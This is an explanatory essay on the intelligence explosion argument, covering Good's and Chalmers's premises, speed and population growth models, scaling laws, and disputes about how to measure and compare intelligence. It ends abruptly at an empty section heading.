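# From human-level to superhuman AI: scaling, understanding and the intelligence explosion

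## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems design better AI systems. Writers have discussed the possibility since the middle of the twentieth century. They reason that designing computers and programs is intellectual work, so if people build a machine that does such work as well as they do, it can help design its successor. The successor will be an even better designer, and improvements may begin to arrive faster than people alone could produce them. For decades the subject interested only a few mathematicians, philosophers and futurists, but it now has practical importance because AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a briefing from a research organisation that studies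 AI governance, describes an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

### First statements

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, that once machines had begun to think they would probably not take long to outstrip human powers (Turing, 1951).

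Most later writers start from the version of this expectation that the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

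The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out a step that Good left implicit. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. If people designed that machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. This conclusion follows, but it does not establish that the next improvement will be as large as the last or take less time, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong on those two points.

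Good thought people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. Most of the paper's fifty or so pages concern meaning, memory, recall and a "subassembly" theory of the brain. Good adapted the theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that groups of brain cells firing together are the units of thought. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

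### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers broke the road into stages, which he marked by comparison with people. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. Superhuman AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (His own labels are AI, AI+ and AI++.) The argument then runs:

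1. There will be human-level AI, before long, absent defeaters. This is the equivalence premise.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be superhuman AI, soon after, absent defeaters. This is the extension premise.
3. If there is superhuman AI, there will be superintelligence, soon after, absent defeaters. This is the amplification premise.

So there will be superintelligence, before too long, absent defeaters.

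Good's reasoning supports only the amplification premise, since his machine starts out far above any human. Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will in time be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and the emulation would be a human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. Objectors such as John Searle reply that a machine could reproduce everything a person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers set that dispute aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because apparently superintelligent behaviour would transform the world whether or not the machine was conscious.

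The extension premise is based on the expectation that people will reach human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligence. The amplification premise applies Good's reasoning to each successive generation of machines. It depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

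Chalmers's timescales are looser than the word "explosion" suggests. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the sum of the two. He chose these figures to be conservative compared with other forecasts at the time, such as the writer Vernor Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence. Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades of 2010, and put its chance before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He also remarked that "within years" would not be an unreasonable reading of "soon after". But if "soon after" means decades, superhuman AI could come thirty years after human-level AI, and superintelligence thirty years after that. All three premises would then be true, but few people would say that anything had exploded. An intelligence explosion in the sense used here requires progress to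 speed up, in addition to AI reaching the levels described in the premises.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a law against the research, a general loss of interest in it, or a superhuman AI that saw no advantage in building its own replacement. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because counting everything that might stop superintelligence as a defeater would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. If better designs are too hard for even a superhuman AI to find, the amplification premise is false, whereas if a government bans the search, the premise may be true and the ban is a defeater. Shortages are harder to classify, as Chalmers acknowledged, because a laboratory without enough chips either has a capacity it cannot use or never had the capacity.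 He thought motivation was the most likely source of defeaters.

### Knowledge, scaling and self-improvement

Three years before his famous paper, Good (1962) sketched in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* how people might build such a machine. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so he suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby "at many times the expense", and a small percentage more would pay for "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

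That sketch combines three claims, though each can be true while the others are false. The knowledge claim is that people lack the design, and that once they have it the machinery will be within reach. The scaling claim is that people can take the design past the human level by scaling it, which means giving essentially the same design more computing power, data, size, running time or copies. The self-improvement claim is that superhuman systems will design better ones.

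If knowledge was the obstacle and somebody finds the design, it may still fail to work at larger sizes. Good himself suggested in a note that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might meet insuperable problems of organisation, much as a business can grow too large to run, though he thought there were better explanations of why people are not cleverer. Brain emulation is another case because, as Chalmers pointed out, making an emulation of a human brain more faithful does not make it more intelligent beyond a certain point.

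If researchers have had a workable design for years and every gain has required bigger computers, the knowledge claim is false and the scaling claim may well be true. The date at which AI passed the human level would then depend on the price of chips, and no new discovery would be needed.

Scaling past the human level does not guarantee self-improvement either. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, on the Extropians mailing list in November 1996. Getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings take *longer* over each step than their predecessors did. Such a world could have superhuman scientists and many discoveries without an intelligence explosion.

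Self-improvement could happen without scaling. The first human-level AI might be an emulated brain that nobody can usefully enlarge, but a team of emulated scientists on fast computers might still find a different and better design. Chalmers allowed that self-improvement could even begin below the human level, with a system that was poor at most things but able to design a better version of itself, though he knew of no clear example.

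Chalmers's extension premise is broader than the scaling claim, because it would also be true if people got from human-level to superhuman AI by some quick new discovery. Evidence that scaling works therefore supports the premise, but the premise could still be true if scaling fails. The knowledge claim is not one of his premises, although he believed it and called software the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) similarly named a general theory of problem solving as the most critical bottleneck. The knowledge claim affects timing, because if computers kept getting cheaper while everyone waited for the design, there might be plenty of hardware on which to scale it at once.

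Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) combined the extension and amplification premises into a single step. They defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This definition does not obviously accommodate people who expect superhuman AI but doubt that it would improve itself quickly.

### Faster machines and more of them

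Yudkowsky had an answer to Hanson's worry about increasingly difficult tasks: the machines would not need to get smarter, because it would be enough for them to get faster. Suppose that engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Replace the engineers with human-level AIs that run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years' work into one, and the doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The times add up to

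2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

at which point, on paper, speed is infinite. This is a speed explosion, and it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers did not count extra speed as extra intelligence, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a paper meant to augment Chalmers's, also treated the two separately.

Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the doubling rule itself needed a more detailed argument. Chalmers records that Yudkowsky later dropped the argument from hardware trends. The argument's weak point is its assumption that every part of the work speeds up along with the designers. If building and testing a new chip always takes a month, the generation time (the time one round of the feedback takes) can never fall below a month. Speed would keep doubling about once a month but would never become infinite. But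 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that self-improving AI might bring research to dangerous speeds even with a linear speed-up.

Chalmers traced the speed explosion to Solomonoff's 1985 essay, but the series of shrinking intervals is not there. What Solomonoff put into equations was mainly growth in the number of researchers. He supposed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, that the rate of this progress is proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that somebody keeps spending money on artificial ones. Write *c* for the size of the whole community, human and artificial, with *c* = 1 at the start; *x* for the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start; and *R* for the rate of spending. Then

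d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*,

where *A* = (ln 2)/4 gives the doubling every four years as long as *c* stays at 1. When the artificial researchers are as numerous as the human ones were, *c* is 2 and the doubling takes two years. Combining the equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because the growth of *c* depends on its square, any positive spending makes *c* reach infinity in a finite time. With *R* = 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, this takes a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff did not believe *c* would actually become infinite. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought hundredfold growth in 11 years was very likely.

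No single machine in this model has to be more intelligent than a person. The same is true of GovAI's version, in which only thousands of people now do frontier AI research and copies of an AI system able to do their work could add the equivalent of millions more. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff doubted that adding separate machines is the best use of hardware. He reasoned that two scientists working more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, but the parts of one large machine would share all their information in full detail, so a machine *n* times as large should produce far more than *n* times as much.

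The three kinds of growth could occur together. Chalmers imagined machines that need two subjective years to design a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, just under four years would have passed, and the machines would be about a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. Physics would eventually limit this growth, but Chalmers claimed only that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near that limit.

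### Compute, training and scaling laws

Solomonoff and Good wrote about hardware and programs, but the discussion today uses the terms of machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system acquires its abilities from data or practice. The leading systems are artificial neural networks, which are in effect formulas with billions of adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers automatically during training. It gives the network an example, such as the opening words of a sentence, compares the network's guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over a vast amount of text. Further training may have the network attempt problems, then adjust the numbers to make whatever led to good answers more likely.

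Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, with its numbers held fixed. Training is expensive, but the developer does not have to repeat it for each copy. Solomonoff recognized this advantage in 1985. He wrote that teaching a very intelligent machine would cost a great deal, but teaching the next one would cost very little because people could transfer the contents of the first machine's memory. A human research community, by contrast, has to educate every new member from the beginning.

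Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training or inference. More compute generally produces a better model, and a scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, for how much better. An invented example shows the usual shape. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute cuts a model's prediction error by a fifth (leaving aside the error that no model could avoid, since text is never fully predictable). If the error is 100 with one unit of compute, it is 80 with ten units, 64 with a hundred, and about 51 with a thousand. In symbols, the error is 100 × *C*^(−0.097), where *C* is compute. The improvement is steady and a developer can forecast it before paying for the larger run, but halving the error takes nearly 1,300 times the compute. A scaling law of this kind predicts only the error, and it can't be used on its own to work out how much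 more a system can *do* when its error falls from 64 to 51.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the method, such as a better arrangement of the network or a better procedure for adjusting its numbers. Researchers often measure it by the compute it saves. In the example, if someone finds a method that gets the same results with a tenth of the compute, a developer with a hundred units can train a model that would previously have taken a thousand, and the error falls from 64 to 51 with no additional chips. AI systems that could find such methods themselves could improve their successors even if the world's stock of hardware didn't grow.

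## What counts as human level and as beyond it

Whether AI has reached or passed the human level depends on which humans it is compared with, and on which abilities. Chalmers compared human-level AI with the average human and superhuman AI with the most able human. He defined superintelligence as being as far above the most able human as that human is above a mouse. A system about as able as a good engineer would therefore be human-level but not superhuman, and the extension premise is needed to get from there to AI that surpasses every human. He fixed the human baseline at present standards and counted people with brain implants as artificial systems, so human enhancement cannot raise the threshold.

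### A system that is good at mathematics and bad at planning

A system might prove theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove, yet be unable to organise a family's week. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few fields, even a pocket calculator. To place a savant among Chalmers's levels, we have to combine its abilities into a single value. Chalmers assumed for simplicity that some measure of intelligence does this, but he did not say how to calculate it.

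Whether a system counts as human-level or superhuman can depend on how its scores are combined. In an invented example, the average person scores 1 in both mathematics and planning, the most able person scores 2 in both, and the system scores 10 in mathematics and 0.2 in planning. The system's average is 5.1, which makes it superhuman. If we multiply its two scores and take the square root, which penalises unevenness, it gets 1.4 and is human-level but not superhuman. If only the weakest ability counts, it gets 0.2 and is below human level.

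Good avoided the problem by requiring his machine to far surpass every human in *all* intellectual activities, a condition that *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) states formally. By that standard, a machine merely as good as the best human poet would not be superintelligent, whatever else it could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), required only that a superintelligence greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest". There is no agreed rule for human-level AI, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* the philosopher Toby Ord reports a common feeling that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will require roughly human performance on most capabilities, which the savant lacks.

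### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

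An ordinary mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would get through an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds and a forty-year career in about two weeks. To that mind, an answer that takes a person one minute to speak would seem to last nearly 17 hours, and a month-long laboratory test would seem to last 83 years. Bostrom suggested that such a mind might cope with this slowness partly by being tiny or by living in a virtual world. He estimated that digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons, so a thousand is a cautious figure, though fast components do not guarantee fast thought.

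The fast mind would be a superintelligence for Bostrom but only human-level AI for Chalmers, who did not count speed as intelligence. Much of this difference is about terminology, since Chalmers accepted that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an explosion. But there is also a real question of whether a large amount of ordinary thought can match exceptional thought. Chalmers remarked that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, seems to determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. If he is right, an average mind might not produce what Turing did even after a thousand years of thought.

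A million ordinary minds at ordinary speed do best on work that divides into parts. The notes give looking up a fact on the internet as an example of work that divides poorly. One person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups also spend time communicating, and companies and governments often respond more slowly than their members. The notes therefore suggest that a single fast mind could match or beat any comparable group. A group benefits from its members' different approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

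A million ordinary minds would not automatically be a superintelligence. Some companies already employ more people than that, and Bostrom's definition, quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), requires the group to outperform "any current cognitive system" by a vast margin across many very general domains. Digital minds might meet this standard because, unlike human colleagues, they could share memories and have the same goals. Without those advantages, adding more minds may help little. In a comment on the notes, one reader reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly cancelling the growth in the number of scientists. This is weak evidence, because it was the reader's own count from four lists of advances, without published data. Another reader, who worked on graphene, offered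 a different explanation, that the simple experiments are done and each new one is harder. That reader also doubted that science would keep its present pace if its workforce shrank to the size it had in the 1700s.

The quality form is the hardest to imagine, because people could not fully understand an example of it. Bostrom relied on analogies with other animals and with people who lack a particular cognitive ability. A chimpanzee given a thousand extra years would presumably not arrive at quantum mechanics. Perhaps some other mind could likewise grasp things that people never could.

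Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so each could indirectly do whatever the others can do directly. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further. It reserves the term AGI for a fully general system that has all human abilities and more, and argues that such a system could already achieve all three forms. This makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing, so the paper settles the debate about how quickly one follows the other "from definitions", in favor of a sudden transition. But the definition doesn't make superintelligence arrive any sooner, because if AGI is so far above people, the slow part may be getting from human level to AGI.

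### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that a quality superintelligence is possible. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, starts from the premise that all thinking is computation. A computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other computer, and Deutsch holds that the brain is such a computer. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

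Some experts give the human level a special status, which *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) connects to the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis is well established, but it concerns idealised machines. It states that a human with unlimited resources can compute a function on the natural numbers if and only if a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an infinite tape, can compute it.

Deutsch also holds, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that any thinking entity must work in fundamentally the same way as people do. By "thinking" he means creating explanations, which people do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he defended this view by responding to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics because they had hardware adapted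 to it. Deutsch answered that any such hardware can only be another computer. It would affect the rest of a brain through electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that calculated the same signals could give a person the same ability.

If this is right, nothing will ever surpass people as far as people surpass mice, except in speed and memory. It would also mean that beings with the same capacity can achieve vastly different amounts. Deutsch himself points to the hundreds of thousands of years in which people had the brains to innovate but hardly did, which he blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas.

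Patel objected that people do not seem equally able even to understand one another's ideas. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that for so many people the obstacle must be software, meaning what they have learned and what they want to learn. An adult might, for example, like to speak Chinese but not enough to study it. Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unidentified trait that leads different families to treat them alike. He offered no evidence for such a trait, and inherited differences in the brain seem a simpler explanation. But those differences would not refute universality, because they might be differences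 in speed or memory, which Deutsch allows.

A better reply is that the limits Deutsch concedes are enormous. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that he confuses what a machine can compute in principle with how well it performs. Two computers can both be universal even if one is useless for a job that the other finishes in a second. Deutsch conceded to Patel that many travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe. With 30 cities there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips. Checking a billion of them every second would take about ten thousand times the age of the universe, but a cleverer method solves the problem on an ordinary computer. Deutsch can say that people are able to learn this method, but until they do, a mind that already knows it can solve problems that are beyond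 them.

Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. A person with enough paper could work through every step of a chess program by hand and make its moves without seeing why any of them was good. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that one can in principle convert a neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. It argues that limited memory and attention may keep a person from grasping even fairly easy concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a more hopeful position, "Strong Explanatory Optimism", the view that people could understand future AI systems given enough time, good concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. The opposing possibility is that such systems use "alien concepts",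 which affect their behavior but which people fundamentally cannot comprehend.

Nobody has shown that concepts beyond human understanding exist, and Deutsch may be right that they do not. Their existence matters less for an intelligence explosion than it may seem, because the argument is about what systems can do in a given time. Deutsch expects the technology that speeds up AI to speed up human thought as well. But an AI system can move to a faster chip as soon as the chip exists, while nobody yet knows how to move a brain to faster hardware. Patel also doubted that people could easily expand their speed and memory. If they can't, AI could do far more than people in the same time, even if people could in principle understand all of its thoughts.

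### Doing without a single measure

Chalmers's levels assume that intelligence is a single quantity, or at least that one can rank minds by it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained about this after hearing Chalmers lecture in New York. In an account published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he wrote that Chalmers had refused to define any of the three levels. When the audience asked about intelligence, Pigliucci wrote, Chalmers retreated to an unspecified quantity "G", linked to unspecified abilities by an unspecified mathematical function. Chalmers's published paper partly answers him by defining the levels and treating G formally, but its definitions still take a measure of intelligence for granted.

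People who agree that intelligence is real still disagree about what it is. The AI researcher François Chollet, as Ord describes his view, holds that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills *efficiently*. Measuring it therefore means dividing capability by what went into it, such as training data, built-in knowledge and compute. Suppose one system reaches a given strength at chess after a thousand games and another needs ten million. They are equally capable, but all else being equal, the first learns ten thousand times as efficiently. So on Chollet's view, a system could match people on every test and still be less intelligent than they are. *Human ≠ AGI* quotes his remark that there is no a priori reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound.

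Chalmers tried to restate the argument so that it would hold even if there is no such thing as intelligence. He replaced intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. In one of his examples, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability.

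Suppose people have a G of 1 and can create a system with a G of 1.1. Under the proportionality condition, a system with 1.1 times its creator's G can create systems with at least 1.1 times the G of any its creator could create. The new system can therefore create one with a G of at least 1.21, which can create one with at least 1.331, and after *n* generations G is at least 1.1ⁿ. It passes 100 by the 49th generation. H does not have to increase in proportion to G. If a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, the process needs 73 generations instead of 49. The calculation does not specify how long a generation lasts.

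The restatement depends on how good the savant is at designing AI systems, not on its overall rank. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) similarly argues that an explosion needs only the abilities that concern improving intelligence. The savant need not become a good planner itself, because Chalmers's argument also works if G goes along with the ability to *create* systems that have H. A savant that plans badly might still build a system that plans well. But designing AI may itself involve months of deciding which experiments to run and in what order. In that case, bad planning would make the savant a bad designer, and its mathematical ability would not be self-amplifying.

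Chalmers's reformulation does not show that any capacity has the property he requires of G. Gains might shrink with each generation, as in his example of a 10 per cent improvement followed by 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. At that rate, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. An explosion in G also would not guarantee an explosion in every H. Chalmers found the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and regarded the strength of such correlations as an open question. He noted that they need to hold only within some type of system that people or their successors can build, which is a weaker requirement than holding for all possible minds.

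### An order is not a scale

The condition on G contains the word "proportionate", so it depends on the numbers one assigns to systems. Ord argues that even if everyone agreed on how to *rank* all AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not determine those numbers. He thinks this problem is much less widely recognised than the lack of an agreed concept of intelligence.

Ord uses chess as an example. Researchers often rate players by Elo score, which is, apart from some constants, the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent of fixed strength and gains 100 points a year. Its odds of winning are 10 to 1 after four years, 100 to 1 after eight, and 1,000 to 1 after twelve. The same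 progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning, and Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

The same change of scale can break Chalmers's argument, as Chalmers acknowledged. If each system can build one with twice its own score, successive systems might score 2, 4, 8 and 16. Taking base-2 logarithms turns these scores into 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each system still improves on its creator, but by a shrinking proportion, so the proportionality condition fails. If superintelligence means a hundred times the first system's score, reaching it takes seven more generations on the original scale and 99 on the logarithmic one. Chalmers responded by accepting only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of intelligence. This excludes absurd scales, but intuition probably can't choose between Elo and odds. The mouse comparison has a similar weakness, because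 ranking a machine above the ablest human and that human above a mouse doesn't establish that the two gaps are equally large.

Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. If a quantity grows without limit before some finite date, its logarithm does too, so Ord can ask whether a model of self-improvement reaches infinity without first choosing between the quantity and its logarithm. He calls measures "similar" when unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other. But changing the scale can change whether growth is faster than exponential.

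When performance has a ceiling, some measures of it become infinite once a system reaches that ceiling. Ord gives the example of a system that stops making mistakes. The average time it works before making a mistake becomes infinite, but the percentage of answers it gets right only rises to 100. He makes the same point about the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is roughly the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR uses. The system might still be less creative than a person or need far more examples to learn something new, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute.

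GovAI defines an explosion as years of progress compressed into months, which avoids part of the difficulty. If people working alone would have needed five years to get from one AI system to a particular better one, and automated researchers do it in six months, the work has gone ten times as fast on any scale, because the starting and ending systems are the same in both cases. The comparison needs only a ranking of the two systems and an estimate of how long people would have taken.

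## Whether a design must be understood before it can be extended

The extension premise covers the step from AI about as able as an average person to AI more able than anyone. Chalmers gave a short argument for it:

1. If there is human-level AI, its makers will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, people will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend the method.
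3. Extending the method will yield superhuman AI.

So, absent defeaters, if there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be superhuman AI.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Chalmers took lines 2 and 3 to follow from this definition, so his argument depends almost entirely on line 1. That line could be false, because some ways of making human-level intelligence aren't extendible. Chalmers gave the example of biological reproduction, the usual way, which is not obviously extendible.

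Teaching may be another example. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument, in which a "superteacher" trains still better teachers and sets off a teaching explosion. Chalmers answered that people can train ordinary teachers, but that no simple extension of the training would obviously produce a superteacher. He added that the limited capacity of the human brain might make the gains shrink.

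Line 3 requires more than the definition of extendibility, however. Suppose that on some agreed measure the average person scores 100 and the most able person scores 200. If a method produces an AI that scores 100, and people can easily improve the method until it produces one that scores 120, the method is extendible, but neither AI is superhuman. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that the step to superhuman AI does not require this and that "small finite extendibility is enough". The method can have a limit, as he says, but that limit must be above the level of the most able person, and the gap between the average person and the most able may not be small.

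In support of line 1, Chalmers pointed out that better products soon make almost every information technology product obsolete. He also allowed that the first human-level AI might come from a method that can't be extended, and that this AI could soon help people find a method that can. The record of obsolete products is only moderately good evidence, since engineers designed most of those products piece by piece. A mind produced in some other way might be harder to improve.

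The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in one of 26 commentaries on the paper, attacked the qualification "absent defeaters" instead. By Chalmers's account, Prinz started from Bostrom's idea that superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that simulated people would far outnumber unsimulated ones. Prinz argued that if an intelligence explosion is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are probably living in a simulation. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we built a superintelligence that threatened them. Chalmers replied that the creators would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards. He thought the risk of something escaping was greatest in simulations that somebody was watching, so the creators would have little to fear from the rest. Prinz also suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons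 might end humanity first, and Chalmers accepted that his conclusion holds only if they don't. If Prinz is right, people are less likely ever to see superhuman AI, but that is no reason to think that a method which reached the human level would stop there.

### Recipes, workings and theories

A more common objection is that nobody can improve on the human mind without first knowing how it works. Engadget's *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence* (2016) quotes the view that sufficiently advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". It also quotes Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and well-known AI optimist, who said in 2006 that powerful hardware would not be enough and that people needed to understand the brain's principles of operation. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander went furthest, arguing, in Chalmers's summary,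 that people could not design anything more intelligent than themselves until they knew themselves completely and had a finished psychology of human thought.

"Understanding" can mean three things here. People may have a recipe, a procedure that reliably produces the system. They may know how the finished system works, meaning what its parts do when it solves a problem. Or they may have a theory of cognition, a general account of what any system needs in order to think, from which they could derive new designs on paper. People can have a recipe without the other two. Farmers got better cattle by breeding from their best animals long before anyone knew about genes, and they could extend the method just by continuing it.

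Chalmers gave Aleksander much the same answer. A copy of a brain could reach the human level without much theory, and the theory could come later, once people could experiment on the copy. Artificial evolution and machine learning might take a route unlike the one that led to human intelligence, and then knowledge of the human mind would not be necessary. The extension premise therefore requires a method for building AI that people can improve. Whether they can improve it without knowing how the system works or having a theory of it depends on the method.

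### Hand-written programs, evolution and brain emulation

Programmers know at least in outline how a hand-written program works, because they designed it. To write a human-level AI by hand, they would probably also need something close to a theory of cognition, since they would have to spell out every step of the thinking. Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach AI this way, but he expected that if someone did, the program could be improved in several respects, like almost every program yet written.

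Understanding how a program works does not guarantee that it will gain much from more compute. For example, a simple chess program might check every possible sequence of moves up to a certain length. If each position has about 30 legal moves, searching one move further takes about 30 times the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can search only about two moves further, counting each player's moves separately. The program's developers understand it perfectly, but to improve it greatly they need a better idea, such as a way to ignore unpromising moves.

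In artificial evolution, people write a procedure that makes random changes to a population of programs, tests them, and keeps the most successful as parents of the next generation. They understand the procedure but may have no idea how the resulting programs work. They can still scale it up by using larger populations, more generations and harder tests. Chalmers considered simulated evolution the most plausible way to an intelligence that could create something smarter than itself, according to a New Atlantis report on one of his talks. Extending the process past the human level is harder because a test that every human-level program passes no longer separates better programs from worse ones. The programs could instead compete with one another, so that the test would get harder as they improved, without anyone having to redesign it.

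Evolving AI might still be too slow to be practical. Intelligence did evolve on Earth, but this may tell us little about how hard it is to evolve, because anyone asking the question must live somewhere it evolved. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, raised this problem in their commentary on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers agreed with them that octopus intelligence, which evolved separately from human intelligence, is some evidence that intelligence is not extraordinarily difficult to evolve. He still decided to rely mainly on brain emulation to show that human-level AI is possible, giving the argument from evolution a secondary role.

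Brain emulation gives the extension premise much less support. Emulating a brain would mean scanning it and simulating its cells and connections on a computer. This would require knowing how individual cells behave, but it would require no theory of how they produce thought together. Greater fidelity stops adding intelligence once the emulation behaves as the original person does, so Chalmers concluded that emulation could contribute to superhuman AI only with the help of another method.

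Emulation could still help a great deal. He suggested running emulated researchers on faster hardware or in large clusters, modifying the emulations to make them more intelligent, and using them to study how thinking works. The makers of an emulation could save a copy, alter one type of connection, and give the altered and unaltered copies the same problem, whereas nobody can restore a living brain to an earlier state. They could also make thousands of small random changes, keep those that helped, and repeat. This artificial evolution would start from a human mind and could begin before anybody had a theory of how thinking works.

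Foresight Institute's *more thoughts on the singularity summit* objects that Chalmers dismissed emulation too quickly. It argues that human societies prove that superintelligence is possible, and proposes putting a thousand emulated brains "in a box" and running them as fast as the hardware allows. At a thousand times normal speed, they would do a million person-years of thinking in a year. Whether or not this counts as superhuman AI, the group would be well placed to search for an extendible method, so emulation could indirectly make Chalmers's premise true.

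But emulation may be a long way off. Arkady Plotnitsky, another commentator, argued that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers noted an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that emulation might be possible within decades, but he was a little sceptical of it. He guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining structure that matters to intelligence, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these figures seat-of-the-pants estimates.

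### Trained networks

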